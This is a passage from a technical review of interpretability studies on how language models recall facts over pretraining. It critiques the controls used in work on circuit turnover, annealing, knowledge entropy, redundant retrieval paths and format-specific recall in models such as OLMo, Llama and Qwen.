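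A part can therefore seem, from a ranking, to have left the mechanism when it has only changed its role within it. Fact-answer heads in OLMo-7B could also have changed roles rather than left. Xu has only one run per model and too few checkpoints to tell whether departed heads return, so these results are better evidence of what can happen than of how often it happens.

### What annealing changes

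Many developers end pretraining with annealing, in which they lower the learning rate towards zero and switch to more carefully selected text. Li and Subramani examined OLMo 2 1B at eight checkpoints from the main stage and two taken after annealing on about 51 billion more tokens each.

On indirect-object identification, removing the circuit reduced the model's accuracy more than removing the same number of random components did. The difference was 50–70% of the model's normal accuracy from 9 billion tokens until the end of the main stage, but only 9–13% after annealing.

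Part of the drop may come from how the circuit was defined, although the model appears to have stopped relying on it. A component counted as part of the circuit only if it ranked near the top for at least 95% of the prompts. In a narrower version of the circuit, the components that met this condition made up 19–26% of each prompt's set during most of the main stage and 7% after annealing. If the broader circuit shrank in the same way, the researchers removed fewer components from the annealed models, which would do less damage.

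The random comparison is also unreliable in such a small model. OLMo 2 1B has only 272 heads and MLP layers, so removing even a few at random lowers accuracy considerably. If random removal did more harm after annealing, the measure would fall even if the circuit mattered as much as before.

Something clearly changed during annealing, because accuracy rose from 2% to 37% on simple addition and from 38% to 98% on a multiple-choice task about colours. Li and Subramani attribute these gains mainly to the new text, which probably contained more material like the tests. The carriers in OpenCoder, however, changed more slowly during annealing. The two results are compatible, because a model can reorganise one task's circuit while most of its neurons stabilise. In both cases, the text and the learning rate changed together, so neither result shows which was responsible.

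### Which controls the studies of facts have used

The studies of facts have applied some of these controls, but no single study has applied all of them.

Hakimi and colleagues tried moderately different thresholds for attention heads but didn't switch any heads off. Wang and colleagues masked only the neurons that ranked highest at the checkpoint being tested, and didn't mask a random set for comparison. Neither study used evenly spaced checkpoints throughout.

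Ou and colleagues ran the most useful test of whether a model's earlier circuits still work later in training. They tested later checkpoints using the circuits found in earlier ones, which still worked, but less well. Their facts came from continued pretraining, and nobody has run this test on facts a model learned in its original training. Zhou and colleagues came closest to measuring noise, by checking whether changes in OLMoE's neurons recurred on new text, but they studied subject areas such as medicine and law, not individual facts.

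For facts, the main missing control is to measure the same checkpoint again with different prompts. This matters most for OLMo's neurons, where checkpoints 100,000 steps apart shared only about 11% of the top-scoring set. In OpenCoder, roughly 30–50% of the carriers stayed the same over 50,000 to 100,000 steps, with almost the same number of tokens per step. The important neurons may really change faster in OLMo, or the scores may be noisier. To find out, researchers could split Wang and colleagues' 906 prompts in half within each relation and score the same checkpoint with each half. They could also remove an early checkpoint's top neurons from the final model and compare the loss of recall with the loss from removing equally active neurons chosen at random.

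## Whether recall becomes more distributed

The components that matter for recall can change without becoming more numerous, so turnover alone doesn't show whether recall spreads over more of the network. Researchers who call recall "distributed" may mean any of four things:

- More components take part in recalling a fact.
- The components that take part are more equal in importance.
- The model has backups that can supply the answer if the usual components fail.
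- The model uses different components for the same fact when the request takes a different form.

A model can satisfy one of these and fail another. In an invented example, a model correctly names the capital of France as long as "Paris" gets at least 80% of its normal support.

| | Early checkpoint | Late checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Heads taking part | 4 | 10 |
| Share of the support | 25% each | 91% from one head, 1% from each of the others |
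| Entropy of the shares | 1.39 | 0.50 |
| Top head removed | 75% left, wrong answer | a spare head adds 85%, right answer |

More heads take part at the late checkpoint, but their importance is far less even than at the early checkpoint, where all participating heads are equally important. Only the late model has a backup. The table also covers only one prompt, and the late model might use ten other heads for a multiple-choice question about the same fact.

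### More heads, lower entropy

The number of active heads in OLMo-7B rose from 113 to 423 during pretraining, while circuit entropy fell in all four models that Ou and colleagues trained on new facts. Both can happen in one model, as the example shows, but these results come from different models and different kinds of training. The circuits also had a fixed number of edges, which capped their entropy. With 8,000 edges, entropy can't exceed ln 8,000, or about 9.0, even if many edges outside the circuit begin to contribute.

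An entropy H is easier to interpret as e^H, the number of equally important components that would have the same entropy. In the example, this effective number falls from 4 to about 1.6, although the number of heads rises from 4 to 10. Neither study reports both numbers for the same checkpoints, so the two studies don't show whether participation and evenness really move in opposite directions.

### Knowledge entropy

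Kim, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Knowledge Entropy Decay during Language Model Pretraining Hinders New Knowledge Acquisition*, measured how evenly activation was spread across MLP neurons over the original pretraining of OLMo, though not for individual facts. They averaged the absolute value of each neuron's activation over all the tokens in 2,000 training texts. In each layer, they divided these averages by their sum and calculated the entropy of the resulting shares, using the same formula as for circuit entropy. A model's knowledge entropy is the sum of these values over its layers. It fell steadily in both OLMo-1B and OLMo-7B, in every layer and most in the last one. It also fell in Pythia-1.4B.

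The decline in entropy is tiny, however. The plot that compares three text collections for the 1B model covers only the range from 143.3 to 143.9. OLMo-1B has 16 layers with 8,192 MLP neurons each, so perfectly even use would give an entropy of 16 × ln 8,192, or 144.2. Even a fall across the plot's whole range would have reduced the effective number of neurons per layer only from about 8,050 to about 7,760. Late in training, the model still used nearly all its neurons almost equally, at least on average.

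That average also doesn't show how many neurons a model uses on any one token. Knowledge entropy would be at its maximum even if each token activated a single neuron, as long as every neuron was activated equally often. The measure therefore shows how evenly a model uses its neurons over a whole body of text, and a model could have high knowledge entropy while recalling each fact with very few neurons. It also ignores the lengths of the neurons' output vectors, so a neuron with a large activation may still add little to the hidden state.

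### Does lower entropy make new facts harder to learn?

The gradient for each output vector is proportional to its neuron's activation. Kim and colleagues therefore suspected that when fewer neurons are active, training keeps changing the same vectors, and new facts overwrite old ones.

They took OLMo checkpoints from different points in pretraining and trained each on about 210 million tokens of biomedical abstracts, mixed with 130 paragraphs about invented entities. Seventy of these paragraphs appeared ten times, each time in a new paraphrase, and the other 60 appeared once. They measured learning as the relative improvement in the average log-probability of the correct answers to 1,950 test sentences. They measured forgetting as the relative drop in performance on six standard benchmarks, most of which test common sense or school science.

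The table gives their results for OLMo-1B at two learning rates.

| Starting checkpoint | Learning, rate 0.0004 | Learning, rate 0.0001 | Forgetting, rate 0.0004 | Forgetting, rate 0.0001 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step 118,000 | 25.2% | 21.6% | 10.5% | 2.4% |
| Step 369,000 | 24.8% | 23.0% | 12.9% | 3.2% |
| Step 554,000 | 21.4% | 23.7% | 17.0% | 4.6% |
| Step 738,000 | 18.8% | 22.6% | 19.5% | 7.3% |

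At the higher learning rate, used for the main results, later checkpoints learned less and forgot more. After this training, the last checkpoint even assigned a lower probability than before to facts that had appeared only once. Knowledge entropy correlated with learning (0.94) and forgetting (−0.96), but almost any quantity that changes steadily during pretraining would correlate about as strongly.

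At the lower rate, the last checkpoint learned slightly more than the earliest. A checkpoint has the same knowledge entropy whichever learning rate is used next, so low entropy can't by itself explain why late checkpoints learned less at the higher rate. The jump in learning rate may matter more, since OLMo's rate had decayed by the end of pretraining and the new training raised it again. Forgetting, however, increased at both rates.

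Kim and colleagues also intervened directly by scaling up the input weights of the less active half of the neurons in the last checkpoint. The model then learned more and forgot less. Making these neurons even less active had the opposite effect. The intervention is better evidence than the correlations, but the modified model still learned less than earlier checkpoints with similar entropy, and the same change harmed the final performance of the checkpoints from steps 118,000 and 369,000.

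Models don't seem to get worse at learning facts as pretraining goes on. *LMEnt* (2025) describes a model that learned and forgot facts throughout pretraining, with the highest share learned in the last 20,000 steps, when the learning rate was lowest. This fits Kim and colleagues' results at the lower learning rate much better than it fits their main results.

### Several routes through the subject's name

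OLMoE's smaller losses under ablation hint at backups, but they don't show which other route the model used. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, looked for such routes during subject enrichment. They used 2,000 correctly answered prompts for each of two finished models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. For "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", the procedure was:

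1. Copy the hidden states at "Angela Merkel" from one layer into all later layers, so that those layers can't develop them further. The earliest layer at which the model still answers "German" is the end of the main path.
2. Run the prompt again with "Bill Gates", for whom the answer is "English", and store the states at his name.
3. In the Merkel prompt, send her name's initial vectors straight into a higher layer. Put Gates's states into the layers in between, so that any later token reading from them gets information about Gates.
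4. Choose the longest jump that preserves "German", then repeat from that layer until reaching the end of the path.
5. Search again without the end point from step 1, so that the path can use any layer of the model.

| | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Layers in the model | 32 | 36 |
| Main path: average end layer | 4.6 | 8.0 |
| Main path: average length, counting the initial vectors | 5.9 | 8.0 |
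| Main paths that skip at least one layer | 33% | 79% |
| Prompts with a different second path | 80% | 83% |
| Second path: average end layer | 13.9 | 18.1 |
| Second path: average length | 9.5 | 10.5 |
| Prompts with a working mixture of the two paths | 35% | 33% |

The main paths usually needed several layers, which counts against the idea that one layer holds a whole fact. They were less scattered than the paper's title suggests, at least in Llama, where two thirds of them skipped no layers. The second paths skipped far more, on average about 6 layers in Llama and 10 in Qwen.

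The last state on a path was often not enough. When Hochman and colleagues kept only that state and its copies in later layers, replacing everything below with Gates's states, the main path failed for 44.5% of Llama's prompts and 56% of Qwen's. Other tokens must therefore read the name at several depths. About 15% of paths needed these reads as early as the first layer, before the model should have found the attribute. In those cases, later tokens may be collecting the name and looking up the fact elsewhere, as Lv and colleagues found for capitals in GPT-2 small.

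The second paths show that later layers can derive the attribute from the name's raw vectors. In normal use, however, those layers receive states that earlier layers have already processed, and Hochman and colleagues acknowledge that the model may never use these paths without an intervention. A second path also counts as different even if only one of its layers differs from the main path, and its position depends on the test. When Hochman and colleagues filled the skipped layers with the most recent Merkel state instead of Gates's states, the average end of Llama's second path moved from layer 13.9 to 17.7.

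Both models had finished training, so the experiment cannot show whether the redundancy grew, shrank, or stayed the same during pretraining.

Backups aren't always this easy to find. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a search in four models for a second circuit that distinguishes living things from lifeless ones. After researchers removed the main circuit, the same method found almost nothing that could replace it. A backup could still exist across a much larger set of connections, and the task isn't factual recall.

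Single neurons can also have a large effect on recall. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched seven models for neurons that respond strongly and consistently to one entity, whatever the prompt asks about it. In Qwen2.5-7B, they found a candidate for each of 200 popular entities, nearly always in the first six layers. When they reversed and tripled the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama, the model's score for facts about him fell from 1.0 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump hardly changed. Of the 200 neurons, 131 had a similarly selective effect.

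Reversing a neuron pushes the hidden state the wrong way rather than just removing the neuron's contribution, so this result does not establish that the step has no backup. Yona and colleagues also replaced names with "X" and activated the matching neuron. On 109 questions that the model could answer with the name present, the right answer then reached the top five in 63% of cases, compared with 2% when they activated another entity's neuron. They chose the activation strength separately for each entity, which makes success more likely.

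They conclude that these neurons represent entities rather than words, since misspellings and translations of a name activate the same ones. But some of the neurons may respond mainly to the last word, because "Madrid" and "Atlético de Madrid" share a neuron in their list, as do "Troy" and "Helen of Troy". The effects were much weaker in the other model families, including OLMo.

### The same fact in six formats

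*LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases* (Elhelo, Globerson and Geva, 2026) is the most detailed study of how recall depends on the form of the request. It follows Olmo 3 7B through 105 checkpoints: 100 from the main stage of pretraining, two from its later stages, and three from post-training, which turns the model into an assistant. It uses 230 facts, 46 each about capitals, official languages, the countries of landmarks, company headquarters and musicians' instruments.

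Each fact was tested in six formats, with ten wordings per format. A fact counts as present in a format once the average probability of the correct answer's first token, adjusted for guessing, is above 0.6. A format counts as usable once at least a quarter of the facts are present in it.

If all formats read from one shared store, a fact that is present in one format should be present in every other usable format too. In symbols, for a fact f and a format t,

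E(f, t) ≤ max(E(f, other formats), E(t))

where E is the checkpoint at which something first appears. Suppose the model can complete "The capital city of France is" from step 85,000, and multiple choice becomes usable at step 99,000. The model should then pass the multiple-choice question about France by step 99,000.

Elhelo and colleagues excluded 349 of the 1,380 combinations of fact and format, half of them because the fact had first appeared in the format being tested, which left nothing to predict. In 47.9% of the remaining 1,031, the fact was absent when it should have been present under the shared-store account. The figure for the 32B model was 50.3%. For the 7B model, thresholds looser or stricter than 0.6 gave similar results.

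| Format | Usable from | Facts present on time |
|---|---|---|
| Complete a plain sentence | step 70,000 | 31.9% |
| Fill in a blank | step 70,000 | 47.4% |
| Open question | step 85,000 | 49.7% |
| Multiple choice | step 99,000 | 72.3% |
| Multiple choice, pick the wrong answer | step 868,000 | 41.9% |
| True or false | long-context stage, after the main stage | 65.3% |

The prediction is too strict for a fair test of a shared store. A format becomes usable when only a quarter of the facts are present in it, so up to three quarters can still be missing. Even with one store, many facts would appear late in the multiple-choice format if the model was still learning to answer such questions. A fact that appears one checkpoint late (about 14,000 steps) counts the same as one that never appears.

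The threshold is also harder to reach in some formats than in others. A plain sentence such as "The capital city of France is" can continue with "a" or "one of", which lowers the probability of "Paris" even if the model can recall the answer. That may be why plain completion has the lowest rate.

A single store in which facts gradually grow stronger could also explain the direction of the failures, because a weakly stored fact would pass the easy formats first. Elhelo and colleagues note that recognising an answer takes less knowledge than producing it. Facts that the model could complete, fill in or answer openly appeared in the other formats on time at rates of 40% to 94%. For facts that it could pick from given options, the rate was only 3% to 42%, leaving aside true-or-false questions.

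### A growing interaction

A second test doesn't depend on when facts appear. Elhelo and colleagues split the log-probability y of each correct answer into parts:

y = average + fact effect + format effect + interaction + wording noise

The fact effect is how much easier a fact is to recall than other facts in every format, and the format effect is how much easier a format makes recall for every fact. The interaction is whatever depends on the particular combination of fact and format. The paper argues that the interaction should be zero if all formats read from one store, but it was significantly different from zero at every checkpoint.

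| Checkpoint | Format | Fact | Interaction | Wording noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| About step 14,000 | 84% | 3% | 4% | 9% |
| End of main stage | 60% | 10% | 10% | 19% |
| End of midtraining | 36% | 13% | 12% | 39% |
| End of long-context stage | 12% | 22% | 18% | 48% |
| Final assistant model | 3% | 35% | 23% | 39% |

The interaction grew to 23% of the variance, but most of the growth came after the main stage. The comparison also changes there, because the three post-training checkpoints received prompts in a chat format instead of plain text to complete. In a single analysis of all 100 main-stage checkpoints, an interaction that stayed the same throughout accounted for only 2.3% of the variance.

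These percentages also have to add up to 100, so when the format effect fell from 84% to 3%, the others had to rise. The fact effect rose faster than the interaction. The two were equal at the end of the main stage, but in the final model the interaction was two thirds as large as the fact effect. By this comparison, the model's recall of a fact became *less* dependent on the format.

An interaction can also arise from a single shared store. Suppose the store holds one fact strongly and another weakly. In multiple choice, both correct answers might reach a probability of 0.99, while in open questions they reach 0.95 and 0.30. The difference in log-probability between the two facts is zero in the first format and 1.15 in the second, which counts as an interaction. The test therefore rules out only a shared store whose effects on log-probability are purely additive.

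### Masks for one fact in one format

Elhelo and colleagues searched for model components that matter for one fact in one format. They searched only finished models, the instruction-tuned versions of OLMo 2 (7B and 13B) and Gemma 2 (9B and 27B). They kept only facts that the model recalled well in every format, dropped plain completion, and added some two-step questions.

Their method is a learned mask, which assigns every attention head and MLP neuron a 0 (selected) or a 1 (left alone). An optimiser adjusts the mask to satisfy several goals at once:

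- *Necessity*: with the selected components switched off, the probability of the correct answer should fall to chance.
- *Sufficiency*: the prompt contains a placeholder such as "xx" instead of "France", and the selected components receive their activations from the normal prompt. The model should then answer "Paris" again.
- *Specificity*: neither intervention should affect the same fact in other formats, or other facts in the same format.
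- *Sparsity*: the mask should select as few components as possible.

Masks for the same fact could not share components. The researchers trained each mask on five wordings and tested it on two others.

For official languages in OLMo 2 7B, switching off the selected components lowered accuracy on the target by 29% to 89%, depending on the format. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, changed by no more than 8%. Restoring the components' activations recovered 69% to 102% of the accuracy lost to the placeholder. Results were similar for other relations and models, including Gemma 2 27B, where the drops ranged from 10% to 93%.

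The test on new wordings matters because wording alone can change which components a model uses. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (2026) reports that GPT-2 small used different circuits for different sentence patterns in one grammar task. In *Data-driven Circuit Discovery for Interpretability of Language Models* (2026), a circuit from one version of a task explained the model's behaviour on another version in fewer than half of the pairs tested. Some mechanisms carry over, however. Yao and colleagues could control subject-verb agreement in Pythia with activations from a different sentence pattern. The masks still worked on new wordings of the same format, so they didn't depend on exact sentences.

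The masks separated some formats better than others. Elhelo and colleagues scored each mask from 0 (complete separation) to 1 by averaging the share of the target's accuracy that survived, the damage to other facts, and the damage to other formats. Scores averaged 0.11 for formats in which the model produces the answer and 0.21 for those in which it judges given options, so the judging formats seem to share more with the other formats.

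Elhelo and colleagues also let the models write out their reasoning before answering. For the landmarks in Gemma 2 9B, switching off a format's own components lowered accuracy by 20% to 72% when the model answered directly, but by only 12% to 30% when it reasoned first. Switching off another format's components lowered accuracy more when the model reasoned first, by 11% to 31%, compared with up to 8% for direct answers. They conclude that reasoning draws on the components of several formats, which would make each format a possible backup for the others.

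The model's recovery when it reasoned is good evidence that the fact was still available by another route. The greater damage from other formats' masks is weaker evidence, because the optimiser penalised each mask for harming other formats only when the model answered directly, and did not penalise masks for disrupting reasoning. A random mask of the same size would have been a useful control.

### Separate copies or a shared store?

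Elhelo and colleagues argue against the possibility that format-specific components all read a fact from one shared store instead of holding separate copies. If they did, switching off the store should damage the fact in every format, and switching off the components that one format uses to read the store should damage every fact in that format. The masks had neither effect. They also argue that any component that serves only one fact in one format already contains information about that fact.

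This rules out a mask made up entirely of a shared store or entirely of general reading machinery. It doesn't rule out a mask with a little of each. Suppose an answer needs a score of 10, and the France store and the multiple-choice machinery contribute 6 each. A mask removes 1.5 from both:

| Question | Score after masking | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| France, multiple choice | 4.5 + 4.5 = 9 | wrong |
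| France, open question | 4.5 + 6 = 10.5 | right |
| Japan, multiple choice | 6 + 4.5 = 10.5 | right |

This mask passes the tests of necessity and specificity, even though every part of it is used for either all formats or all facts. The damage to the other two questions is only partial, so it does not show up in accuracy.

The sufficiency test gives some reason to doubt this explanation, because restoring so small a part of the store shouldn't be enough to restore the answer. But the restored activations come from a run in which the model had already retrieved the answer. A late neuron that passes on "Paris" in one format could therefore restore it without storing anything about France. Each country in the capitals data has a different capital, so testing other countries wouldn't distinguish such a neuron from one that stores information about France.

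The specificity goal also steers the search away from shared components. If OLMo 2 had a store that every format used, a mask containing it would harm recall in the other formats, so the optimiser would avoid it. The masks can therefore show that format-specific components exist, but they can't rule out a shared store. Finding one would require searching for masks that damage a fact in every format while sparing other facts.

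Low overlap between masks is also inconclusive, because masks can differ even when the knowledge and the format are the same. When Elhelo and colleagues allowed masks for the same fact to share components, the average overlap between formats was still only 0.05 for neurons, compared with 0.004 for random sets. Bayazit, Foroutan and colleagues (2023) developed the original version of the method in *Discovering Knowledge-Critical Subnetworks in Pretrained Language Models* and ran it on GPT-2 small with different random seeds. The masks for the same set of facts overlapped by only 3–4% when they selected single weights, and by 34–44% when they selected neurons. Removing the weights from three seeds together raised the model's perplexity on those facts about five times as much as removing one seed's weights, so each search probably found a different part of a larger, redundant set of weights.

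The neuron figure suggests that 0.05 is low, but Bayazit and colleagues used a different model and larger masks. Elhelo and colleagues didn't train a second mask for the same fact and format, which would have given the right comparison. They leave open how many sets of components can support a fact within a single format.

Behaviour alone can't show whether a model holds separate copies of a fact or uses a shared store. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models had stored a fact by checking if they could supply it when given the Wikipedia passage that leads up to it. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 models had stored 95–98% of 2,150 facts by this measure, but without reasoning they couldn't reliably answer questions about 25–33% of them. Reasoning recovered 40–65% of the stored facts that models couldn't recall directly. Calderon and colleagues interpret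 the failures as trouble reaching stored facts. The gap is partly due to their definitions, because a fact counted as stored if the model passed either of two tests, but as known only if it passed all four questions. The results would also look the same if the model had a copy of the fact that worked only in the context of the original passage.

The best evidence for sharing comes from Jang and colleagues. After training on other capitals, their Pythia model could recall new ones in forms that the training text had never used for them. The text contained no separate copy of these facts in those forms, so at least in that small model, one stored fact could serve several ways of asking.
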